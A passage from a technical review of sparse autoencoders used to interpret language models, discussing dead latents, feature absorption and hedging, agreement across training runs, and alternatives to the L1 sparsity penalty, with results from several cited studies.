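Some latents die before the penalty has any effect. Simon and colleagues studied activations with a large average vector μ compared with their variation from token to token. A random encoder row that points away from μ gets a negative reading on every input. Let r be the length of μ divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. For a random encoder without biases, tested on 100,000 inputs, the expected share of dead latents is

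Φ(−4.26/r),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. This is about 0.001% for r = 1, 20% for r = 5 and 39% for r = 15, and it approaches 50% as r grows.

Training can revive these latents if the encoder subtracts a learned bias, because gradients through the live latents still update that bias. But this is slow when μ is large, and in experiments with r = 20, freezing the bias left the latents permanently dead. Subtracting the average input before training, or starting the bias at the geometric median, avoids the problem. The problem mostly affects models of proteins and images, and Simon and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders with no dead latents on every language model they tried.

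Another experiment tested the L1 penalty on its own, using centred activations from the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5. No latents were dead at the start, but the largest of four L1 coefficients killed about 80% during training. A strong enough penalty can therefore kill latents without any other cause. Ghost gradients helped somewhat with these deaths, but not with those caused by activations with a large average.

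### Is the L1 solution too abrupt for the encoder?

Chaudhry and colleagues attribute much more of the problem to L1. They call the problem feature starvation and argue that it occurs because a shallow encoder has to approximate the LASSO solution when dictionary directions are similar.

For example, suppose two latents are active and the input moves by 0.1 in the direction that favours the first over the second. The best value of the first then rises, and that of the second falls, by 0.07 if their directions are at right angles, by 0.32 if the cosine between them is 0.95, and by 0.71 if it is 0.99. If each input has only one best solution, the solution changes continuously but very steeply with the input, although the paper calls it discontinuous. An encoder needs large weights to follow these changes. According to Chaudhry and colleagues, gradient descent keeps the weights too small for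 this, and the encoder instead pushes the unstable latents below zero.

Their remedy is an adaptive elastic net. It changes the loss to

½‖x − x̂‖² + λ₁(w_1 f_1 + … + w_m f_m) + λ₂(f_1² + … + f_m²).

The squared term makes the best solution less steep. Each weight w_i depends on a running average of latent i's activation, including tokens where the activation is zero. In the Llama experiment, w_i is the square root of a reference value divided by this average, limited to the range 0.01 to 10. The reference is the mean for the most active 5% of latents. All weights equal 1 at the start of training, and the adaptive weights are phased in later.

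It is not obvious why this should keep latents firing, because the formula penalizes rare latents more. A latent whose average is a hundredth of the reference gets ten times the usual penalty. Chaudhry and colleagues attribute the more even use of latents to larger penalties on frequently active ones, but their formula gives those latents smaller penalties. The squared term also has little effect on a pair of similar directions. With the λ₂ of 0.0001 used for Llama, it reduces the change in the example only from 0.71 to 0.69, though it could matter more for large groups.

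The main results compare the elastic net with TopK, without the transposed start or the extra loss for dead latents. Explained variance is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction accounts for:

| Data | Target L0 | Dead, TopK | Dead, elastic net | Explained variance, TopK | Explained variance, elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, similar directions | 16 | 97.7% | 40.9% | 0.470 | 0.507 |
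| | 32 | 96.5% | 41.0% | 0.547 | 0.665 |
| Pythia-70M | 16 | 2.3% | 6.6% | 0.680 | 0.632 |
| | 32 | 13.9% | 1.3% | 0.760 | 0.719 |
| | 128 | 12.0% | 3.1% | 0.904 | 0.854 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 88.0% | 55.4% | 0.505 | 0.199 |
| | 64 | 80.2% | 45.0% | 0.580 | 0.400 |
| | 128 | 80.3% | 39.3% | 0.656 | 0.469 |

TopK loses more latents than the elastic net in every row except Pythia-70M at an L0 of 16, where the elastic net loses almost three times as many. On Llama, the elastic net keeps far more latents alive but reconstructs the activations much worse, so many of the extra live latents may contribute little. Chaudhry and colleagues trained on only about 400 million tokens, and they suggest that some of the remaining latents died because there was too little data for rare features.

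The synthetic result has another possible explanation. All 1,024 directions share a large common component, which gives them pairwise cosines of about 0.9. Each input is a sum of 16 of them with strengths between 1 and 3, so the common component is present in every input. The average input has length about 30, while the variation around it has length about 3.4, so their ratio r is roughly 9. The formula from Simon and colleagues predicts that 32% of latents in a ReLU autoencoder are dead before training. Their version for TopK, where a latent must also rank among the 16 largest, predicts 95%. These are close to the final figures of 41% and 98%. The encoder in this experiment doesn't subtract a bias, so a ReLU latent that starts dead can't recover. A large average input could therefore explain most of the deaths, even without a steep LASSO solution.

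The Pythia results also give no clear evidence that similar directions make latents stop firing. As L0 rises from 16 to 32, the share of dead latents rises sixfold, but the highest cosine similarity between two TopK columns barely changes, from 0.986 to 0.989.

### Can the theory and the April result both hold?

The LASSO solution gets steeper as directions become more similar, and a shallow encoder may well approximate it poorly. But this doesn't have to kill latents, because an encoder can return inaccurate values while its latents stay active. Chaudhry and colleagues prove that their squared term limits the steepness, but only argue informally that a steep solution leads to dead latents. In April, Anthropic used an L1 penalty and a shallow encoder and kept over 99% of latents alive. That result contradicts the claim that this combination inevitably kills many latents, but it is compatible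 with the weaker claim that a steep solution can make the encoder less accurate.

The training methods may explain much of the difference. Chaudhry and colleagues initialized the encoder and decoder with separate random weights and applied the L1 penalty from the first step. Their learning rates were 0.001 for Pythia and 0.0005 for Llama, which are 20 and 10 times Anthropic's default, so with Adam, a latent that fires after a long pause moves 10 to 20 times as far. Bricken and colleagues had already listed a high learning rate among the causes of dead latents.

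The April recipe may also work partly by keeping directions further apart. The older recipe often produced nearly identical latents, but Anthropic did not report cosines for the new one. A direct test would be to train a plain L1 autoencoder on Pythia-70M with the April recipe, then add the elastic net and change nothing else. If the plain version already kept nearly all its latents despite cosines near 0.99, steepness would be a poor explanation for why latents die.

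## Does the penalty favour the wrong features?

A latent can fire regularly and still match nothing that the language model represents. In the earlier feature absorption example, the model represents "starts with S" and "is the word *short*" along perpendicular directions g and s. Merging the two into one latent lowers the L1 norm on "short" from 2 to 1.41 without changing the reconstruction. The reduction grows with the number of features. For k perpendicular features of strength 1, the L1 norm is k with separate latents and √k with one merged latent, so merging four features halves the penalty.

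L0 also falls, from 2 to 1, so any penalty or hard limit on the number of active latents favours the same merger. An autoencoder limited to one active latent per input would have an error of 1 on "short" with separate latents, but no error with the merged one.

The two penalties differ when merging makes a latent weaker without switching it off. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, trained a small L1 autoencoder on artificial data with a specific feature that occurred only together with a general one. The general feature's strength varied around 1. The autoencoder learned a merged latent for the specific feature and used the general latent to make up the difference:

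| General feature | Specific feature | Merged latent | General latent | L1 norm | L1 norm with separate latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.27 | 0.22 | 1.49 | 2.00 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.27 | 0.12 | 1.39 | 1.90 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.26 | 0 | 1.26 | 1.75 |

In the top two rows, both codes have an L0 of 2, so an L0 penalty would not distinguish between them, but the learned code's L1 norm is about a quarter lower. This fault, which the paper calls partial absorption, therefore comes from L1 in particular. So does the fault in the earlier example, where minimising L1 activated three latents instead of two.

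### How a general latent loses its exceptions

In full feature absorption, the general latent does not fire at all when the specific one does. Chanin and colleagues prove that the L1 penalty favours this by describing a gradual path from the correct solution to the absorbed one. Let δ rise from 0 to 1, and change two of the weight vectors:

- The general latent's encoder row becomes g − δs.
- The specific latent's decoder column becomes s + δg.

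On "short", the general latent then has the value 1 − δ and the specific latent has the value 1. Their contributions add up to (1 − δ)g + (s + δg) = g + s, so the reconstruction is perfect at every point on the path. In the proof, the specific latent's column grows to a length of 1.41, and the L1 norm falls from 2 to 1. If the penalty multiplies each latent's value by its column length, it is proportional to (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which falls from 2 to 1.41. It falls all the way along the path, so gradient descent meets no barrier.

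Even a very small penalty favours absorption because the reconstruction error is zero throughout. In the paper's main toy experiment, an L1 coefficient of 0.00003 was enough.

To look for absorption in a real model, Chanin and colleagues prompted Gemma 2 2B to give the first letters of words. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the model's activations and compared the autoencoders' latents with it. Most of the autoencoders came from Gemma Scope, a public collection that uses the JumpReLU design.

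In one autoencoder with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 seemed to detect words starting with S. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of cases it detects, was 0.81. But it did not fire on "short", although the probe detected the S and the model could spell the word. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fired instead. The cosine between its decoder column and the probe was 0.12, about a fifth of that for latent 6510, but latent 1085 was about five times as active, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

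The researchers then set each latent to zero in turn and measured how far the score for the correct letter fell relative to the average score for the other letters. The effect was more than 6 for latent 1085 and well below 0.5 for every other latent. When they removed the probe's direction from latent 1085 and repeated the test, the effect disappeared. This is good evidence that the model was using the "starts with S" component inside the "short" latent.

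For a larger survey, they counted a case of absorption only if the probe was right, all the main latents for the letter were inactive, and one other latent had a clearly dominant effect. This misses partial absorption and cases where several latents absorb the feature together, so it probably underestimates absorption. It also stops working after layer 17, because by then the model has moved the spelling information to another token. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests, avoids this limit by measuring how much each latent contributes along the probe's direction.

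The survey found absorption in every autoencoder tested, including L1 autoencoders trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B and TopK autoencoders trained on Llama. Among the Gemma Scope autoencoders, absorption was more common with larger dictionaries and lower L0. That makes sense, since a larger dictionary has more room for specific latents and a lower L0 adds pressure to merge features. Replacing L1 with another sparsity method therefore does not remove the problem, but the study included too few L1 autoencoders to show whether they have more or less absorption than the others.

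Bricken and colleagues had seen something similar in 2023. Their latent for Arabic script did not fire on five examples of the prefix "al-", Arabic for "the", and a different Arabic latent fired in exactly those places. This may have been absorption by an L1 autoencoder, but the language model may also have a real feature for the prefix.

### Hedging when there are too few latents

Absorption requires a latent for each of the two features. If the dictionary has room for only one latent, that latent mixes in part of the missing feature because this lowers the reconstruction error. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call this separate fault hedging in *Feature Hedging*. Such mixing also happens when L0 is too low.

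One of their examples has a general feature that occurs alone on 30% of inputs and together with a specific feature on another 10%. Suppose a single latent uses the same unit vector for its encoder row and decoder column. If that vector is the general feature's direction, (1, 0), the average squared error is 0.1, all of it from failing to reconstruct the specific feature. The lowest error is 0.07, at about (0.96, 0.29). Adding an L1 penalty with λ = 0.1 turns the best direction less than 0.2 degrees towards the specific feature.

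They also trained single-latent autoencoders on two perpendicular features and varied how the features were related. The latent mainly learned the first feature, which was present on a quarter of inputs:

| Second feature present, given first present / absent | What the latent learned | Does a larger λ help? |
|---|---|---|
| 20% / 20% | Only the first feature | Not needed |
| 20% / 0% | Some of the second feature as well | No |
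| 20% / 10% | Some of the second feature at a low λ | Yes |
| 10% / 20% | A negative amount of the second feature | No |

A larger penalty helps in the third case because the mixed latent also fires when only the second feature is present, which adds to the L1 norm. In the second case, the latent never fires on the second feature alone, and in the last case, a negative component cannot make it fire more often. Even with independent features, where the latent was correct, the learned decoder bias included the second feature at a strength of 0.2, which is that feature's average.

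| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Sparsity pressure | Reconstruction error |
| Latents | Both features have one | One feature has none |
| Weights affected | The general latent's encoder row and the specific latent's decoder column | The row and column of the same latent |
| Required relation | The specific feature occurs only, or nearly only, with the general one | Any correlation |
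| Effect of a larger dictionary | Worse | Better |

The last row means that changing the dictionary size reduces one fault but worsens the other. Chanin and colleagues show this trade-off directly with a Matryoshka autoencoder, which also trains its first few latents to reconstruct the input on their own. In a toy problem with one general and three specific features, a very large weight on the first latent's own reconstruction led to hedging, and a weight of zero led to absorption. At a weight of 0.25, the two errors nearly cancelled. Chanin and colleagues do not expect a single weight to work for every feature in a real model.

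To measure hedging in language models, they trained autoencoders on 250 million tokens, then added 64 latents and trained for another 250 million. They also continued training each original autoencoder without the extra latents. If an old latent had been hedging, its column should lose the part that a new latent can now represent. They measured how much of the difference between the two versions of each old column lay in the space spanned by the new columns, and subtracted the same measurement for 64 random directions.

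The result was much higher for dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still above zero at 65,536. Part of it may come from ordinary differences between two training runs. These could also line up with learned columns better than with random ones, because activation vectors vary much more in some directions than in others. The strong dependence on dictionary size is better evidence of hedging than the positive values.

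L1 autoencoders seemed to hedge less than BatchTopK ones, which fits the toy result that the penalty can discourage mixing positively correlated features. But they can still hedge. When the researchers added one latent to an L1 autoencoder with 8,192, the new latent learned to respond to links to CSS stylesheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly in such links.

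### Is "the" in mathematics one feature or two?

Bricken and colleagues found a surprising number of latents that each respond to one token in one kind of text, such as "the" in mathematics or "<" in HTML. One of their larger dictionaries has over a hundred latents that mainly respond to "the" in different contexts. If the language model has one direction for "the" and another for mathematical text, the penalty could have produced these latents, since using one combined latent gives a lower L1 norm than using two separate ones.

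But the model may really use such combinations. Bricken and colleagues note that an MLP layer is well suited to detecting several things at once, so many of these latents may occur there naturally. They also suggest that researchers might be able to treat the latents as a two-dimensional family, which would make them easier to analyse.

Checking a latent's effect on the model's output can't show whether the model has a combined feature or the autoencoder merged two separate ones. In a one-layer model, the effect on the next-token scores is roughly linear, so a merged column has about the same effect as "the" and "mathematics" added together. That effect will look sensible even if the model has no feature for the combination. A control experiment on a model with shuffled weights can't distinguish the two cases either. The group found many single-token latents there but could not make much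 sense of the others, so the more complex latents in the trained model depend on what that model learned. They could still be merged versions of two features it learned.

A better test would compare average activation vectors, without using an autoencoder. If changing from ordinary to mathematical text shifts the vector for "the" by the same amount as the vectors for other tokens, two separate features are enough to explain the data. If the vector for "the" has an additional shift, the model has computed something specific to "the" in mathematical text.

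### What an optimal dictionary must look like

Dorrell derives conditions that any optimal dictionary must meet under the L1 loss, without assuming that the data really consist of sparse features. The simplest version concerns two latents, i and j:

1. Divide latent j's value on each token by its average over all tokens, and subtract 1. The result is −1 whenever latent j is off.
2. Keep only the tokens on which latent i is off.
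3. Check that −cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two columns, lies between the smallest and largest of the remaining numbers.

Independent sparse features pass easily, because each is sometimes strong while the other is off. But if latent i stands for "dog" and latent j for "labrador", then "labrador" is off whenever "dog" is off, so the only remaining number is −1. The cosine would have to be 1, so the two columns must be identical. An optimal dictionary therefore cannot have separate latents for a general feature and a special case of it.

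The autoencoder can have latents that are never active together. Feature splitting produces such latents by giving each dog breed its own latent, with none for dogs in general. Absorption also produces them, because its "dog" latent fires only on dogs without a latent of their own. Dorrell therefore treats absorption as a form of splitting in which one of the categories is "none of the others".

A similar condition applies to features missing from the dictionary. If the dictionary has a "dog" latent but no "labrador" latent, the optimal "dog" column must contain some of the "labrador" direction, even if the model represents the two features at right angles. This is again hedging, derived here for the L1 loss.

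The theory also explains why larger dictionaries keep splitting features. If two latents with different directions are active on a token, a new latent pointing in the direction of their sum would give the same reconstruction with a smaller L1 norm. With enough latents, one optimal solution gives each data point its own latent, although data points in the same direction from the decoder bias can share one. At a local optimum, extra latents stop helping once every reconstruction is within λ/2 of its input. (The paper writes the penalty with a factor of 2, so its threshold is λ.) Reaching that point may take an enormous dictionary if the data is varied. Finding a hundred latents for "the" is therefore weak evidence that the language model has a hundred such features.

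Dorrell tested the pairwise condition on an L1 autoencoder for GPT-2 small. On ordinary text, none of the roughly 14 million pairs among 3,700 sufficiently active latents violated it. Violations appeared when the same autoencoder processed French text, German text or code. On French Wikipedia, for example, a latent for French loan words was active every time a latent for "as" or "like" was. For rare latents, the test mostly checks whether one latent fires only when another does. The L1 autoencoder therefore had no such nested latents on ordinary text, as the theory predicts, but this result can't show whether GPT-2 itself has nested features.

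The analysis assumes that every token gets the best possible code. As explained earlier, a ReLU encoder can compute that code when the columns are at right angles, but only n such columns fit in n dimensions. If the encoder and decoder have separate weights, it is enough that no two columns have a positive dot product, which allows at most 2n columns. Larger dictionaries will generally have some additional encoder error. But even a perfect encoder would not prevent absorption, because the absorbed solution has the lower loss.

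### Do separate training runs agree?

If the loss determined a single decomposition, separate training runs should find it. Nelson and colleagues call a sparse autoencoder identifiable if, with unlimited data, independent runs must learn nearly the same dictionary columns and latent values, apart from their order and sign. They prove that a stable dictionary does not guarantee identifiability, because for some dictionaries, any continuous encoder has an alternative that reconstructs the data equally well but activates different latents on some inputs.

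They also prove that two runs will nearly agree if the following conditions hold:

- **Reconstruction:** The error is low on essentially every input.
- **Distinct directions:** For the latents active on either of two inputs, any combination of values has about the same length as its reconstruction. This is an approximate form of the restricted isometry property from compressed sensing.
- **Varied combinations:** Any latent can be the only one that two inputs have in common, and any two latents can be active on two inputs that share none.
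- **Varied strengths:** For each set of latents that occurs, the values cover a range of combinations.

Nested features are also a problem for the theorem. If "short" always occurs with "starts with S", two inputs can never share only the "short" latent, so a code with separate latents for these features fails the third condition. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the correct code in the case where absorption occurs.

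The second condition is also demanding. If two columns have a cosine of 0.95, the values 1 and −1 have a squared length of 2, but their reconstruction has a squared length of only 0.1. Every pair of latents counts under the varied-combinations condition, so the guarantee would be very weak at the cosines of 0.94 to 0.99 that Chaudhry and colleagues measured. Nelson and colleagues report an average measure of how well their dictionaries meet the condition, but a few nearly identical pairs can go unnoticed in an average.

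Their experiments used variants of TopK, not L1 autoencoders. The most elaborate version allowed negative latents, penalised poorly separated directions and used a five-step encoder. On artificial data with random feature directions, the average overlap between the sets of active latents in two runs (the number shared divided by the number active in either) was 0.997, compared with 0.113 for ordinary TopK. On activations from Pythia-160M, the elaborate version's overlap was only 0.375, compared with 0.398 for ordinary TopK, even though its reconstruction error was lower. The researchers suspect that the remaining problem on Pythia is optimisation.

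Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured agreement at a larger scale in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changing only the random seed. Only 42% of the latents were shared under the strict test described earlier, which requires both the encoder rows and the decoder columns to match. For autoencoders with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

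Adding more runs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine autoencoders, about 35% of the latents in any one of them still had no match in the other eight. Many of the unmatched latents were hard to interpret, but some were quite clear. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the most similar latent in another run had an alignment of only 0.10 with it. A single run can therefore miss interpretable latents that appear in another.

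Agreement fell as the dictionary grew and rose with longer training. It also fell when more latents could be active at once. Paulo and Belrose take this as a sign that absorption is not the main cause of the disagreement, since absorption gets worse when *fewer* latents are active.

On GPT-2, ReLU and Gated autoencoders with an L1 penalty shared more latents across seeds than TopK autoencoders did, even at similar levels of sparsity. Earlier studies of ReLU autoencoders on GPT-2 had found that over 90% of latents were shared, but they used smaller dictionaries, which also increase agreement. The paper does not explain why L1 is more stable. Greater stability does not make the latents more faithful to the language model, because the L1 loss favours absorption whatever the random seed, so separate runs could learn the same merged latent for "short".

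## Can another penalty replace L1 while the ReLU encoder stays?

Fine-tuning after training and the Gated encoder both work around the L1 penalty. A more direct remedy for shrinkage is to keep the ReLU encoder and change the penalty. A better penalty would push weak latents to zero without shrinking strong ones, as a penalty on the number of active latents would, but it would also have a gradient that training can use.

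The table compares five candidate penalties for a single latent with value f, without the factor λ. Tanh rises almost linearly from zero and then levels off at 1.

| Penalty | Formula | Slope | Value at f = 0.1, 1, 10 | Slope at f = 0.1, 1, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | f | 1 | 0.1, 1, 10 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Square root | √f | 1/(2√f) | 0.32, 1, 3.16 | 1.58, 0.5, 0.16 |
| p-th power (here p = 0.2) | f^p | p·f^(p−1) | 0.63, 1, 1.58 | 1.26, 0.2, 0.03 |
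| Tanh (here A = B = 1) | (A/B) tanh(Bf) | A(1 − tanh²(Bf)) | 0.10, 0.76, 1.00 | 0.99, 0.42, almost 0 |
| Smooth L0 (here ε = 0.2) | f/(f + ε) | ε/(f + ε)² | 0.33, 0.83, 0.98 | 2.22, 0.14, 0.002 |

### What a curved penalty gains and loses

These penalties reduce shrinkage, and they can also correct some cases where L1 favours the wrong latents. In the earlier example with five directions, the input was the sum of two of them at strength 1, but L1 favoured three other latents at 0.544 each, because their total was 1.63 instead of 2. The square root favours the correct code, with a total penalty of 2 against 2.21 for the three latents. The smooth L0 does too, with 1.67 against 2.19. Tanh with B = 1 narrowly favours the wrong code, but with B = 4 it favours the correct one. The scale of a tanh penalty therefore has to suit the activations, and so does the ε in the smooth L0. Powers have no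 such scale, because multiplying every latent by 10 has the same effect as changing λ.

A drawback is that the loss is no longer convex, even with a fixed dictionary. Suppose the input extends 1 along a latent's direction, no other active direction overlaps with it, and λ = 0.8. Under L1, the loss is lowest at f = 0.6, and gradient descent gets there from any positive value. Under the square-root penalty, the loss is lowest at f = 0.77, where it is 0.75, compared with 1 if the latent is off. But as f increases from zero, the loss first rises, peaking at about f = 0.04. Gradient descent pushes a latent that starts below the peak to zero, and a ReLU latent that is off gets no gradient to bring it back.

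The slope of any power below 1 also grows without limit as f approaches zero. For the square root, it is 5 at f = 0.01 and 50 at f = 0.0001. *Rectified LpJEPA* (2026), a paper on sparse representations in a different kind of network, notes that this strongly favours exact zeros. Very weak latents can also dominate a gradient step as a result. The slopes of tanh and the smooth L0 are at most A and 1/ε, respectively.

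The tanh penalty barely shrinks strongly active latents. With A = B = 1, it pushes down a latent with activation 5 about 0.02% as hard as L1 does, so the reconstruction error almost entirely determines that latent's value.

The ReLU encoder also suits L1 better than it suits these alternatives. *AbsTopK* (2025) pairs the ReLU with L1, and JumpReLU and TopK with L0. When directions are at right angles, a ReLU with a suitable bias gives the exact L1 solution, as explained earlier. Under the square root penalty with λ = 0.8, the latent's best value stays at zero until the input extends 0.81 along its direction, then jumps to 0.54, which a ReLU can't reproduce because its output is continuous. Changing the penalty can remove the pressure to shrink activations, but the same encoder row and bias still determine both when a latent fires and how strongly.

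### The square root

Riggs and Brinkmann (2024), in *Improving SAE's by Sqrt()-ing L1 & Removing Lowest Activating Features*, tested a square-root penalty on the residual stream of Pythia-70M. They were following up Lucia Quirke's informal observation that this penalty left fewer weak, uninterpretable activations. They trained on 400 million tokens, without resampling or ghost gradients.

At the same L0, replacing activations with reconstructions raised the language model's loss less with the square-root penalty than with L1, except below an L0 of about 15, where L1 was better. The reconstructions improved in direction and especially in length, which is consistent with less shrinkage. The median value of an active latent rose from 0.28 to 0.43. Taking the square root twice, which gives p = 0.25, worked worse than taking it once.

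At equal λ, the square root penalty is larger than L1 for activations below 1 and smaller for activations above 1, as Riggs and Brinkmann explained. But gradient descent follows the penalty's slope, which is steeper than L1's only for activations below 0.25. They also suggested trying √(0.1f), which equals about 0.32√f and so would only change λ.

As a side effect, more latents fired on fewer than one token in 100,000. Riggs and Brinkmann measured frequencies on 100,000 tokens, so these latents never fired in the sample. Many may have been dead, which would be expected if the penalty traps weak latents at zero.

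They also tried the cruder remedy of setting all activations below a fixed threshold to zero after training. This could halve L0 while raising the language model's loss by about 0.08. A single threshold for all latents worked better than thresholds adapted to each one. But removing the weak activations made both the reconstructions and the model's predictions worse, so these activations were not just noise.

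### Lowering p during training

In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues found in early experiments that training with a low p from the start could get stuck in local optima. Their solution was p-annealing, which starts with the L1 penalty (p = 1) and gradually lowers p. They kept p at 1 for the first 10,000 of about 37,000 training steps, then lowered it linearly to 0.2.

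Changing p also changes the size of the penalty. To compensate, the method multiplies λ at each change by the sum of f^p over recent batches with the old p, divided by the same sum with the new p. For example, suppose three latents stay at 0.1, 1 and 10 while p falls from 1 to 0.2. Their values of f^p add up to 11.1 at p = 1 and 3.22 at p = 0.2, so λ grows by a factor of 3.45. At p = 0.2, the penalty pushes the weakest latent 4.4 times as hard as L1 did, and the strongest about a ninth as hard.

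The researchers tested the method on two language models trained on transcripts of chess and Othello games. For these games, one can list properties that the model is likely to represent, such as a knight on f3, and check whether the autoencoder has a latent for each. Their coverage score is the highest F1 score that any latent achieves for each property, averaged over the properties.

p-annealing beat a constant L1 penalty on coverage and on the usual measures of sparsity and reconstruction. It matched the Gated autoencoder on coverage and reduced shrinkage by a similar amount. Gated autoencoders still recovered more of the loss in some cases. None of the methods came close to finding every property. The best coverage of piece positions in chess was 0.48, compared with 0.98 for linear probes trained on the correct answers.

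This is the most encouraging result for a curved penalty with a ReLU encoder, but coverage cannot rule out the problem Anthropic found with tanh. Coverage uses only the best latent for each property, so a group of uninterpretable latents that fire all the time would not lower the score.

### Why Anthropic gave up on tanh

In February 2024, Anthropic reported experiments with a tanh penalty in place of L1. The tanh penalty pushes a barely active latent toward zero as hard as an L1 penalty with λ = A would, but has little effect on a strongly active one. At a given L0, the autoencoders trained with tanh recovered more of the loss than those trained with L1, often by a wide margin.

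However, their latents were much harder to interpret. The team traced this to a large increase in latents that fire frequently, with the most frequent firing on over 10% of tokens. The team tried a wide range of values for A and B and several small changes to the architecture, but none of these helped, and it set the approach aside. It thought fine-tuning without a penalty, as Wright and Sharkey had done, was more promising.

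Anthropic had no solid explanation. One theory was that penalising strong activations is important to how L1 works. The simplest version, that a latent becomes rare if training pushes its values down hard enough in total, doesn't fit the results, because a large enough tanh penalty should then have eliminated the frequent latents too, and it didn't.

This objection is reasonable but may not be decisive. At f = 3/B, the slope of the tanh penalty is only 1% of A, so A would have to be 100 times the L1 coefficient to push a latent with that activation as hard as L1 does. A penalty that large could switch off many useful weak latents first. But a frequent latent probably has some weak activations too, and tanh does push on those.

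### A smooth count with a penalty on rare latents

Farrell (2024), in *Experiments with an alternative method to promote sparsity in sparse autoencoders*, used the smooth L0 with ε = 0.2 on an early layer of GPT-2 small. Farrell also penalized latents that fire too rarely, to prevent dead latents. For each latent whose firing frequency s is below one in 100,000, this penalty is proportional to log₁₀(0.00001/s). A batch of 4,096 tokens is too small to measure such low frequencies, so the method takes the value of s from an average over recent steps and its gradient from the smooth L0.

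Farrell trained five autoencoders with different coefficients and compared them with a public L1 autoencoder for the same layer:

| Penalty | Coefficient | L0 | Mean squared error | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | – | 14.60 | 0.00110 | 3,777 |
| Smooth L0 | 0.00003 | 19.34 | 0.00070 | 79 |
| Smooth L0 | 0.000035 | 16.94 | 0.00074 | 86 |
| Smooth L0 | 0.00005 | 13.76 | 0.00078 | 94 |
| Smooth L0 | 0.00007 | 10.95 | 0.00087 | 161 |
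| Smooth L0 | 0.00009 | 9.27 | 0.00093 | 218 |

Three of the five autoencoders were sparser and more accurate than the L1 autoencoder. Having far fewer dead latents could explain part of this improvement. Without the penalty on rare latents, many latents died and the error was much larger. Farrell also combined the penalty on rare latents with ordinary L1, which gave a similar error but about twice the L0. The replacement for L1 and the penalty on rare latents therefore both seem to have helped.

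One of the new autoencoders had seven latents that fired on more than 20% of tokens, while the L1 autoencoder had none. These latents were fairly easy to interpret. One fired most strongly on the first few tokens of a text, another on the last token, another on short prepositions such as "on" and "at", and another just after line breaks. Very similar latents appeared in all five autoencoders.

Farrell also tried a tanh penalty, which was less effective than the smooth L0 but did not produce frequent latents. This contradicts Anthropic's result. It is hard to know why, because the experiments may have differed in the language model, the layer and the scale of the tanh.

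### Does pressure on strong latents keep them rare?

We can expect frequent latents when a penalty resembles a count. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out in a 2025 Google DeepMind research update that the average L0 is the sum of all the latents' firing frequencies. One latent that fires on 20% of tokens adds as much to it as 200 latents that each fire on 0.1%, so the L0 penalty doesn't depend on how firing is distributed among latents. The average L1 penalty multiplies each latent's frequency by its average strength when active, so it penalizes a latent that is both frequent and strong much more heavily. A penalty that levels off as activations grow removes most of this difference.

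Comparisons between other designs also suggest that L1 discourages extremely frequent latents. On Gemma 2 9B, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found more latents that fire on over 10% of tokens in JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders than in Gated ones, which use an L1 penalty. These latents also tended to be less interpretable. Fewer than 80 of the 131,000 latents (under 0.06%) fired this often, but even 70 latents that each fire on 20% of tokens would add 14 to L0. The Gated autoencoders had about as many latents that fire on over 1% of tokens as the JumpReLU ones, and sometimes considerably more, so L1 does not seem to discourage frequent latents in general.

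Rajamanoharan and colleagues also suggest that the frequent latents may explain JumpReLU's better reconstructions. If so, removing them could bring its frontier back to that of the Gated autoencoder. Frequent latents could also explain the large gains Anthropic saw with tanh.

The Gated autoencoder has few very frequent latents but almost no shrinkage. A strong activation still incurs a large L1 penalty at the gate, but the reconstruction uses a separate value that the penalty doesn't shrink. So even if penalizing strong activations helps keep latents rare, it doesn't have to cause shrinkage.

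Penalising the latents' values may also help training find the same latents from different random seeds. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured how many of an autoencoder's 50 most important latents reappear when training starts from another seed. For ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty, the share was 95 to 100% in every language model tested. For a Gated autoencoder on GPT-2, it was 11%, but adding a penalty on the latents' values raised it to 98%. The share of unexplained variance fell slightly, from 0.157 to 0.146, while L0 rose from 56.8 to 59.9.

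With a weaker version of the added penalty, the share was 89% when the penalty's gradient reached only the parameters that set the magnitudes. It was 10% when the gradient reached only the encoder rows, which the gates also use. The pressure on magnitudes therefore caused the improvement. But latents that reappear in every run are not necessarily rare or easy to interpret.

### Are frequent latents a fault?

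All this assumes that frequent latents are undesirable. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that many of them reflect something real in the language model. They started with an autoencoder trained on a late layer of Gemma 2 2B and identified the latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens. They removed the space spanned by those latents' directions from the activations and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. It learned hardly any frequent latents. When they instead removed the space spanned by an equal number of rarer latents, the new autoencoder learned frequent latents again.

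Many of the frequent latents came in pairs with nearly opposite directions. Latents can't be negative, so a property that varies in both directions needs two of them. Some tracked the position of a token in a sentence, paragraph or text, much like the latents Farrell found. Others affected the confidence of the model's next-token predictions, or promoted tokens starting with a particular letter.

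Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the frequent latents, and they suspect that some are noisy mixtures of rare features. They studied only JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders, and their experiment shows that the activations contain directions that lead these designs to learn frequent latents. An L1 autoencoder has to reconstruct the same directions, but it may use more latents that each activate less often.

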